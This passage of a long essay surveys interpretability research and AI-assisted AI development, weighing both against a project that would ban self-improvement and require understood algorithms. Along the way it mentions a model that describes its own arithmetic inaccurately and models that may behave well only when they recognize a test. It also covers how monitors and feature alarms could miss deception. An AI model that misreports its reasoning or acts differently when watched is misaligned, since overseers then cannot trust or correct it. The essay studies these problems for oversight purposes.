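An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to the next, even if both were trained by the same procedure and solve the same problem perfectly. A project that changed its design and retrained might have to repeat much of the work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more general method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. If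 so, there might be less work to repeat, because engineers who knew the general method would know what to look for. They would still have to find out which version they had before they could attach an alarm to it.

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found that they used nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier and less readable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the analysis. Earlier researchers had looked for patterns with the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, which suits addition. Multiplication is simpler if every nonzero number is written as a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. The network only has to add the exponents 2 and 4, and it can do that on a circle. With the numbers arranged by exponent, a few frequencies again accounted for what the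 network was doing.

So a network that looks unreadable may be running an algorithm that is simple when described in terms nobody has tried. This is good news for interpretability in general, but mathematicians knew about these exponents long before anyone needed them to read a network. If a system does new science, the terms that make its reasoning simple might not exist yet outside the system.

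### Tracing a language model's steps

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic made a much larger attempt, tracing individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that the company had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the findings.

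A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. This is called superposition. To get around it, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons from a different set of parts, called features. The largest version had 30 million features, with only about 235 active at a time on average. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

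The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another on a particular prompt. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a_s*·*w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a_s* is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection. Since the total input to each feature is the sum of these contributions, they can follow an answer back to the words that led to it. Even for a short prompt the full graph may have millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts, and people group the remaining features by meaning.

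When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favor Austin. A shortcut also led more directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the main path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, which changed the output to "Sacramento".

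The model's method of addition is less tidy than the Clock. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the sum at about 92, while another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though the last digits had been 9 and 9. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9 instead, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The explanation correctly predicts that the last digit will change, but not always what it will change to.

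When asked how it had found the sum, Haiku gave a wrong explanation. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens, but the researchers found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate way. A KANSI project therefore couldn't monitor a system like this just by asking it what it is doing.

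Addition is also the easiest case for labeling features, because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had earlier labeled many features from examples of ordinary text and made numerous mistakes. For instance, they had thought that the feature for adding 6 and 9 stood for any sum that ends in 5. The same feature also helped the model predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959, so that the year is 1959 + 36. Nobody can check a feature for deception or for refusing a request on every possible case, so those labels are probably less reliable.

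### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Part of the problem is that the substitute network is not a very close copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts whose next word was not too easy to predict, and its first choice of word matched the model's about half the time. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add a correction for the substitute's errors so that the final output matches exactly. The correction appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained.

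Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly everything. In one test, Haiku refused a request to write a program that searches for passwords, in which the letters had been scrambled as a disguise. The graph showed features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The substitute had probably seen little text like this in training. A monitor would most need to work on inputs like these, where somebody is trying to hide something or the situation is new to the system.

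The method also treats attention as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed this choice to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. For some prompts this omission made the graphs useless.

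A concept may also be divided among more features than expected. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger substitutes divided the concept more finely. An engineer who attached an alarm to a feature labeled "diamond" might similarly find that it detected diamonds in jewelry but not in drill bits.

Finally, the substitute may compute the right output differently from the model it copies. When the researchers changed a feature in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test the important ones on the original model. This is sound practice for studying one prompt, but it would be hard to keep up for a system that answers thousands of questions a minute.

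### Training a network to be readable

A project could change the learning procedure so that the network is less tangled to begin with, instead of untangling it after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight has some effect. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every part of their network to zero. In the sparsest versions, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A network whose neurons have few connections can't easily spread a concept over many of them.

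They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activity. These parts, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

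A person can follow every step of the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The researchers found that the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold, instead of actually counting brackets. This should fail on long lists. If two opening brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over ten words or symbols and only 0.02 over a hundred. When the researchers tried long lists, the model did close them with too few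 brackets. Putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list made the model add too many.

The researchers predicted this weakness from their explanation of the algorithm, whereas a trained adversary found KataGo's weakness and researchers then struggled to explain it. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is probably the strongest evidence that knowing a learned algorithm can provide what was hoped for in the 2015 scenario, at least on a very small scale. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose three that looked simple.

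The circuits also don't explain the whole of these small models. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's parts have 283, plus another 1,217 in components that the researchers left out of the main description. The unused connections presumably serve other tasks. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tried to explain single weights wherever they matter, instead of one task at a time. A substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse transformers had explanations that passed its tests, which was not true of dense models.

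Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Better software might reduce this, but they do not expect sparse models ever to come close to the efficiency of dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They also had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

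In Yudkowsky's 2015 scenario, the careful project has more hardware than its rivals, so it can give up some capability for transparency. That lead probably wouldn't be enough here, because a project with ten times the hardware of its nearest competitor would still have only a tenth to a hundredth of what it needed to match the competitor's model. This loss of capability comes entirely from requiring that people understand the algorithms, not from the ban on self-improvement.

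Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to get some of the benefit with fewer resources. One is to build a series of readable models, up to about the ability of GPT-3 (2020), and learn from them which patterns to look for in larger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators, called bridges, that convert the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a dense model, which became more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect.

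### Proof as a test of understanding

An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, or be right about typical cases and miss the rare ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses a stricter test, which is whether an explanation makes it easier to prove how well a network performs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives a short description of the method, which other researchers have since taken up. Someone writes a program, called a verifier, that uses the network's weights *θ* and an explanation *E* to calculate a guaranteed minimum:

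*V*(*θ*, *E*) ≤ the network's true accuracy.

A good verifier gives a minimum close to the network's true accuracy and needs little computation. Running the network on every possible input and counting the right answers gives a perfect minimum, but it requires no understanding of the network. An explanation has to improve on this by shortening the proof without weakening the guarantee much.

Gross and colleagues used small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs, which a computer can check one by one. Ten numbers give more than 10¹⁸, too many to check this way. But if someone has worked out that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies whatever it attended to, a verifier can check each of these claims separately on far fewer cases and combine the results.

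The researchers found some evidence that better understanding led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. The networks were also simpler than the one that learned modular addition, since they had attention but no layer of ordinary neurons.

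The main obstacle was the small part of each component that an explanation leaves unexplained. In an ablation test, these remainders often cancel out or do no harm, but a proof has to allow for them all pushing in the worst direction at once. If ten components each have an unexplained effect of up to 0.1, a proof must allow for a total of 1.0, although random and independent effects would usually total closer to 0.3. In a network with many layers, the worst case soon becomes so bad that the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but would not rule anything out.

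By this standard, nobody is close to understanding a language model. The circuit-tracing graphs contain error nodes that would invalidate a proof. The standard may be stricter than a KANSI project needs, since engineers rely on bridges and aircraft without proving every property from first principles. It is also incomplete, because a proof about accuracy needs an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition exists for "the largest number", but nobody has an equally exact one for a system that never reasons about manipulating its operators. A guarantee about average accuracy also allows rare failures, the kind that KataGo's adversary searched for.

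### The dispute over full understanding

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on modular addition, no longer expects anyone to understand a large model that completely. He now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic way to give the strong guarantees some people want. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

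In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on tasks that are possible with today's models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. Anthropic's researchers got further with steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, than with more complex methods.

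Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a commentary for AI Frontiers in May 2025. Even Gao and colleagues, who have had some of the best results, admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, better tools will not solve the problem, because a complete account of the model would be about as long as the model itself, and no person could use it.

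*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers who worked on the sparse models, argues that it is too early to give up. Circuits have become steadily simpler and have passed stricter tests, and there are still many promising approaches to the main problem that nobody has tried. Understanding the mechanism also makes it much easier to find out why a model does something odd. The bracket circuit supports this, because there were many possible explanations for why the model sometimes closed lists wrongly, and knowing the mechanism narrowed them to one.

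*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers take the pragmatic approach and judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that take less effort on a practical task, they will drop whatever only adds to understanding. The post also criticizes tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, because the description may be invented and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to it. For monitoring, this could be worse than having no description, because people might trust a false one.

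Partial understanding of neural networks has produced useful results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several, starting in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used visualizations of a network's decisions to design a better image classifier. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it, and this led to better designs for another family of language models. But most of the examples made AI more capable, so they do little to answer Yudkowsky's complaint that progress comes more easily on capability than on alignment.

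Much of this dispute is about where a research group should spend its time, and both sides could be right about that. A KANSI project has a narrower problem, because its safety case depends on particular claims about its system. Engineers can support some of those claims with only partial knowledge of the system. For example, if they have found a feature that is usually active when the system reasons about its operators, they can attach an alarm to it and catch some dangerous cases without knowing how the system does chemistry. A few false alarms may not matter much.

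It is much harder to show that a network never does something. To show that a behaviorist genie does not model people, its makers have to account for everything it computes, including whatever is now left unexplained in the error nodes, because any mechanism they haven't examined could be one that models people. Researchers could come close to this for the modular-addition network because only five frequencies mattered and removing the rest improved the results, but no one has come close for a language model.

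As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model and its bridges only on a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception or the pursuit of goals. This would need much less computing power than explaining everything, and might give engineers a detailed account of the behavior that worries them most. But they would have to choose the relevant examples in advance, and those examples might not cover a system that began to reason about its operators while planning a delivery route.

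## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones

Even a project that understood how its own network works would have to decide whether the network may help design its successor. A company can freeze a model's weights, so that the model never changes itself, and still have it write code for training the next one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use their models in some way like this. If this counts as self-improvement, the second KANSI condition forbids much more than programs like Eurisko, and a project that accepts the condition gives up much more capability.

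K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described this kind of improvement before it was common. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, wrote it as an operation:

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI.

The base AI rewrites the object AI to produce a third system that scores better on the chosen measure. The same program can serve as both the base AI and the object AI, in which case it improves a copy of itself and leaves the original unchanged. Drexler thought such a task raised none of the usual concerns about self-modification.

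He mainly wanted to use the operation to make AI smaller. People would ask a powerful AI they did not understand for the most compact system that could still learn in general. That system would lose its vocabulary, because a vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, and it could not guess the contents of a Chinese dictionary afterwards. It would lose detailed plans about the outside world for the same reason. People would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner a single subject, such as aircraft design. They could also restart a copy from a saved version after every task, so that it kept nothing from one task to the next.

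Yudkowsky's engineers would control an AI by understanding its algorithms, whereas Drexler assumed that nobody would understand them and proposed to limit what the AI knows. Drexler's plan needs the powerful AI to do the compressing honestly. He also assumed that the ability to improve AI would arrive before AI that was dangerous as an agent, or that developers could arrange this by going back to an earlier version. Today's language models suit the plan poorly because they learned to help with research from an enormous amount of human text, and it is unclear how much of that ability would remain if the knowledge were removed.

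### Improvement in the research department

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave a more general account that didn't start from one powerful AI. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up AI research, because people do that research now. This research includes writing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them needs an AI that can do everything. Drexler wrote that "stable systems build stable systems", meaning that a collection of tools could improve AI faster and faster even if no tool changed between its release and its replacement.

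Using AI models to build the next ones could produce an AI that rewrites itself, but does not require one. Drexler thought such an AI would be harder to build than separate tools and would offer little extra. Keeping development separate from the product also lets developers pool data from many copies, spend far more computing power on an upgrade than any one copy could, and test the finished version before releasing it.

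If Drexler is right, a ban on self-modification puts a project at almost no disadvantage, because its rivals gain little by ignoring the ban. It would also prevent very little, because improvements can compound in the research department while every model stays frozen. To have much effect, the ban would have to cover the help that AI gives its developers. Christiano was probably making this point in his comment below the KANSI entry, where he saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI designing AI.

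Drexler did not want to ban AI from helping to build new AI. He thought basic research on algorithms could run quickly with little human guidance, while people closely guided each application, since that is how developers make something useful. He also argued that a system can be transparent enough even if its parts are not, because engineers know how they developed each part, what information it receives and where it can send its results.

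This is a weaker kind of transparency than a KANSI project needs. KataGo's developers knew all of those things about their network but did not know that it would misjudge a ring of stones. Companies also have not kept to the separate, specialized tools that Drexler emphasized. Anthropic uses versions of one general model, Claude, to write code, review it, run experiments and judge whether a session went well. If the model has the same blind spot in each role, it could miss a fault at every check.

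### What the help has added

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced some of the clearest early gains. An engineer gives it a program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini, Google's language model, generates changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve keeps the promising versions and builds on them. It found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important operation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%, and simplified a circuit for one of Google's future AI chips.

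Judging by the two training figures, such gains can be quite limited. If a 23% speedup saved only 1% of the time, the operation took up about 5% of the training run, and even an infinitely fast version could not save more than that. A KANSI project could probably accept this sort of help, because engineers could read and test the new code, and Yudkowsky's comment ruled out only help that made important parts of the system hard to understand or control.

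Anthropic has published broader figures, which are harder to interpret. Most of those below come from its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last comes from an index the company introduced in September.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged production code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same amount of extra progress |
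| Researchers' estimates of their own output with Claude | 4 times, the median of 130 answers in March 2026 | People often overestimate this |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |

The 80% figure may be slightly too low as a count of lines, since Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other software. It is probably much too high as a measure of Claude's responsibility for progress, because an engineer who decides what to build and has Claude write all the code would get no credit.

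The September index comes closer to measuring responsibility. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at AL4 for less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

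OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, and that someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

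On Yudkowsky's 2002 scale, both companies seem to be at the stage where the machine does a significant part of the work but people's creativity still drives most of the progress. They may be near the end of that stage for tasks with a clear score. Anthropic regularly gives new models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

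Claude's judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from the previous November. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers.

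### Help with alignment research

An Anthropic experiment tests a modest version of the claim, probably Yudkowsky's, that AI which designs AI would not help with alignment. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000.

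The agents were of some help, but this only partly supports the critic who disputed the claim below the KANSI entry. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try an idea and check whether it raised their score. The critic had conceded that much alignment work offers no such test. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

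Companies might still direct most of their AI help towards capability. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development went to safety, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Safety's share was higher, at about 12%, in the part of the research that AI drove. However, computing power is a poor measure of effort here, since safety research often takes a lot of time and relatively few chips.

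### Whether people can follow the work

A KANSI project could use AI help freely if its engineers had time to understand everything they accepted. People at Anthropic are already short of that time. The company says that code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. One employee felt unnecessary on days when all went well, but described other days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

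An internal study from October 2026 found that by August, the agents that employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. In some teams, reading all the output from these sessions might have taken more than half the working week, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions that went to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

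Those waiting agents also give a company a reason to review changes less carefully, because the agents would then wait less and produce more. Managers who allowed this would see faster progress, while the loss of understanding might not show up until something went wrong.

Software does almost all of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and selected around 100,000 a week for more automatic checks, of which about 50 reached a person. This may be a sensible way to catch an agent that is trying to do damage. But in the 2015 scenario, people watched what the system was thinking about, and they would not learn how a piece of code works from a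 monitor finding nothing dangerous in it.

Anthropic also acknowledges the risk that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Freezing each model's weights does not prevent this, because a fault can still pass to the next model through the training data, the tests or the code.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

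Code and hours are inputs, so they don't show how quickly the models are improving. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the question from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and did not think that growth in computing power explained it. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that work the models did without researchers might soon matter more.

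The two findings are closer than they look, because 1.9 is just short of a doubling. METR's estimate depends on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

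### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company that works twice as fast with AI help has a large advantage, and a much larger one if each gain makes the next come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether that is happening. They asked about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. They avoided using "recursive self-improvement" as the test because people use the term for anything from a technology that contributes to its own progress to full automation.

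In their model, better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware. If a developer can reach the same capability with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% increase in efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. This is the same condition as *p* > 1 in the simple formula for recursive self-improvement, d*I*/d*t* = *k·I^p*.

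To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

- *r* is the return to research, or the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *e* is how much each additional point of model capability adds to research effort.
- *c* is how much better algorithms raise capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index it is about 6.5, which means that a model gains about 4.5 points for every doubling of efficiency.

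The loop therefore sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for instance, so switching to it would have to speed up Anthropic's research by about 15%.

Nobody has measured *e* directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. They took at face value the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026, which made each point worth about 9%, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a gain of roughly ten times over the same 16 points. Some Anthropic employees said in October that the newest model made them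 up to 12 times as fast, but those were the highest answers in informal polls.

The estimate is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is likely exaggerated and research needs more than human labor. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may be worth more than the first ones. The value of *r* is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than before. If algorithms don't improve faster to match, *r* will fall and the loop will be weaker.

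Limited computing power and uneven improvement could also hold the loop back. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so if a model writes code instantly, its experiments may just wait longer for chips. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a developer needs. If two necessary steps use equal resources and AI cuts one step's use to zero, total efficiency doubles and then stops rising. The small saving from AlphaEvolve's faster operation is an example of this limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help to produce growth spurts that could look like the start of a runaway process and then fade.

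They also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so a careless rival might get much better at improving algorithms without getting any closer to building nanotechnology or carrying out another pivotal act. This would give a KANSI project more time, although they warn that a narrow system might discover a method that suddenly makes models better at everything.

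Limited hardware could also help the careful project. Other researchers have found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which new algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough computing power to exploit them. A rival with a medium-sized cluster would then stop making progress, even with excellent AI help. Yudkowsky's comparison between a large careful organization and a smaller one depends on something much like this. But it would not hold back a careless rival with an equally large cluster.

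### The lead that a careful project would need

If the loop does not yet sustain itself, AI help works roughly like a constant multiplier, and a simple calculation can turn the forgone capability into months. The calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that a project would need *T* months to finish without AI help, and that the help lets an otherwise identical rival work *u* times as fast. The rival needs *T*/*u* months, so the careful project finishes first only if its lead is at least

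*T* − *T*/*u* = *T*(1 − 1/*u*).

For a project that is two years from finishing, the required leads are:

| Speedup from AI help (*u*) | Lead needed when *T* = 24 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.5 months |
| 1.7 | 10 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 4 | 18 months |

The speedup of 1.7 comes from METR's estimate and assumes that AI use accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Across METR's confidence interval, the lead would range from about 7 to 14 months. These figures may be too low, because Anthropic already used some AI help during METR's baseline period and *u* could keep growing over the two years. But they may be too high for a KANSI project that refused only the help it could not understand. Such a project would keep tools like AlphaEvolve but would have to spend time checking their output.

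The required lead cannot exceed *T*, however large *u* becomes. A project that gave up AI help six months before finishing would need a lead of six months at most. Accepting all help until near the end therefore limits the lead a project needs, but by then its engineers might be working with years of code that they had never understood.

Epoch AI's rankings offer a rough comparison. GPT-4 had an unusually long lead after its release in March 2023, but since 2024 a new model has usually taken first place on the capabilities index within months. A lead of ten or twelve months would therefore be exceptional. However, the rankings mostly cover released models, and a company may have a much better one in private. A model may also lose first place to the same company's next model, which does not end the company's lead. And a small difference in score might take a rival a week or a year to make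 up.

A KANSI project would need more computing power as well as having to work without AI help. If OpenAI's sparse models are representative, a readable network needs at least 100 times the computing power of an ordinary one with the same ability. A lead of a few months would not be enough to make up for both disadvantages if the project kept strictly to understood algorithms and refused all AI help.

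### Who has offered to accept the cost

A project needs less of a lead if its rivals accept the same limits. The clearest early proposal for shared limits came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Their statement, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, set out red lines for AI. One is that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not get around it by leaving the old model unchanged and having it build a new one.

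The exception for human approval allows nearly everything companies now do. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still approve and assist with each new model, even if AI writes most of the code. The statement binds no company or government. It calls for governments to register large training runs. Governments would then know that somebody was training a model, but not how much of its design came from an earlier one.

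*A Narrow Path*, a plan published later in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would go further. It is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly by prohibiting AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. This ban comes closer to the wide reading of the KANSI condition, because human approval alone would not make the work legal. The plan would bind developers through national laws and an international treaty, with licenses for powerful systems and controls on computing power. It remains a proposal, and inspectors would have to decide when an engineer's use of a fast AI assistant counts as one AI system improving another.

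Companies have also written their own limits. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework treats a model as critical if it can do fully automated AI research, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic would be well short of that fivefold speedup, although the two measures start from different periods. Companies make these promises to themselves and can revise them, and the promises permit any AI help below the limit.

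The company also has to recognize when it has reached the line. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A sample that small gives outsiders little to check, though people who use a model every day may be good judges of it.

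By June 2026, Anthropic had written that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It thought that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic adopted only one of his proposals on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither commitment forbids using AI to build AI, and Anthropic's offer to pause has no force until there is a way to verify a pause.

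Anthropic considers an agreement about AI training harder to verify than one about missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government and industry jointly develop verification technology and build a data center that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor other countries' AI computing power without their cooperation.

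Such methods suit a pause in training better than a ban on AI help. A large training run uses many chips for weeks, and an inspector might notice its power consumption. A model that suggests a better training algorithm may need only a few chips for an afternoon, and from outside, this work would look the same as serving customers. An inspector would need the company's internal records to see which ideas came from a model and whether anyone understood them before the company used them. Evaluators inside the company could ask for those records. METR had such access at Anthropic in 2026, though Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

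## Attempts to build an understandable system from the start

If engineers can't understand a trained network well enough, they might instead build a powerful AI from parts they understand from the beginning. MIRI and the start-up Conjecture both worked on this. Guaranteed safe AI, a later approach, allows the AI to be opaque but requires a proof that its actions are safe.

### MIRI's minimal aligned AGI

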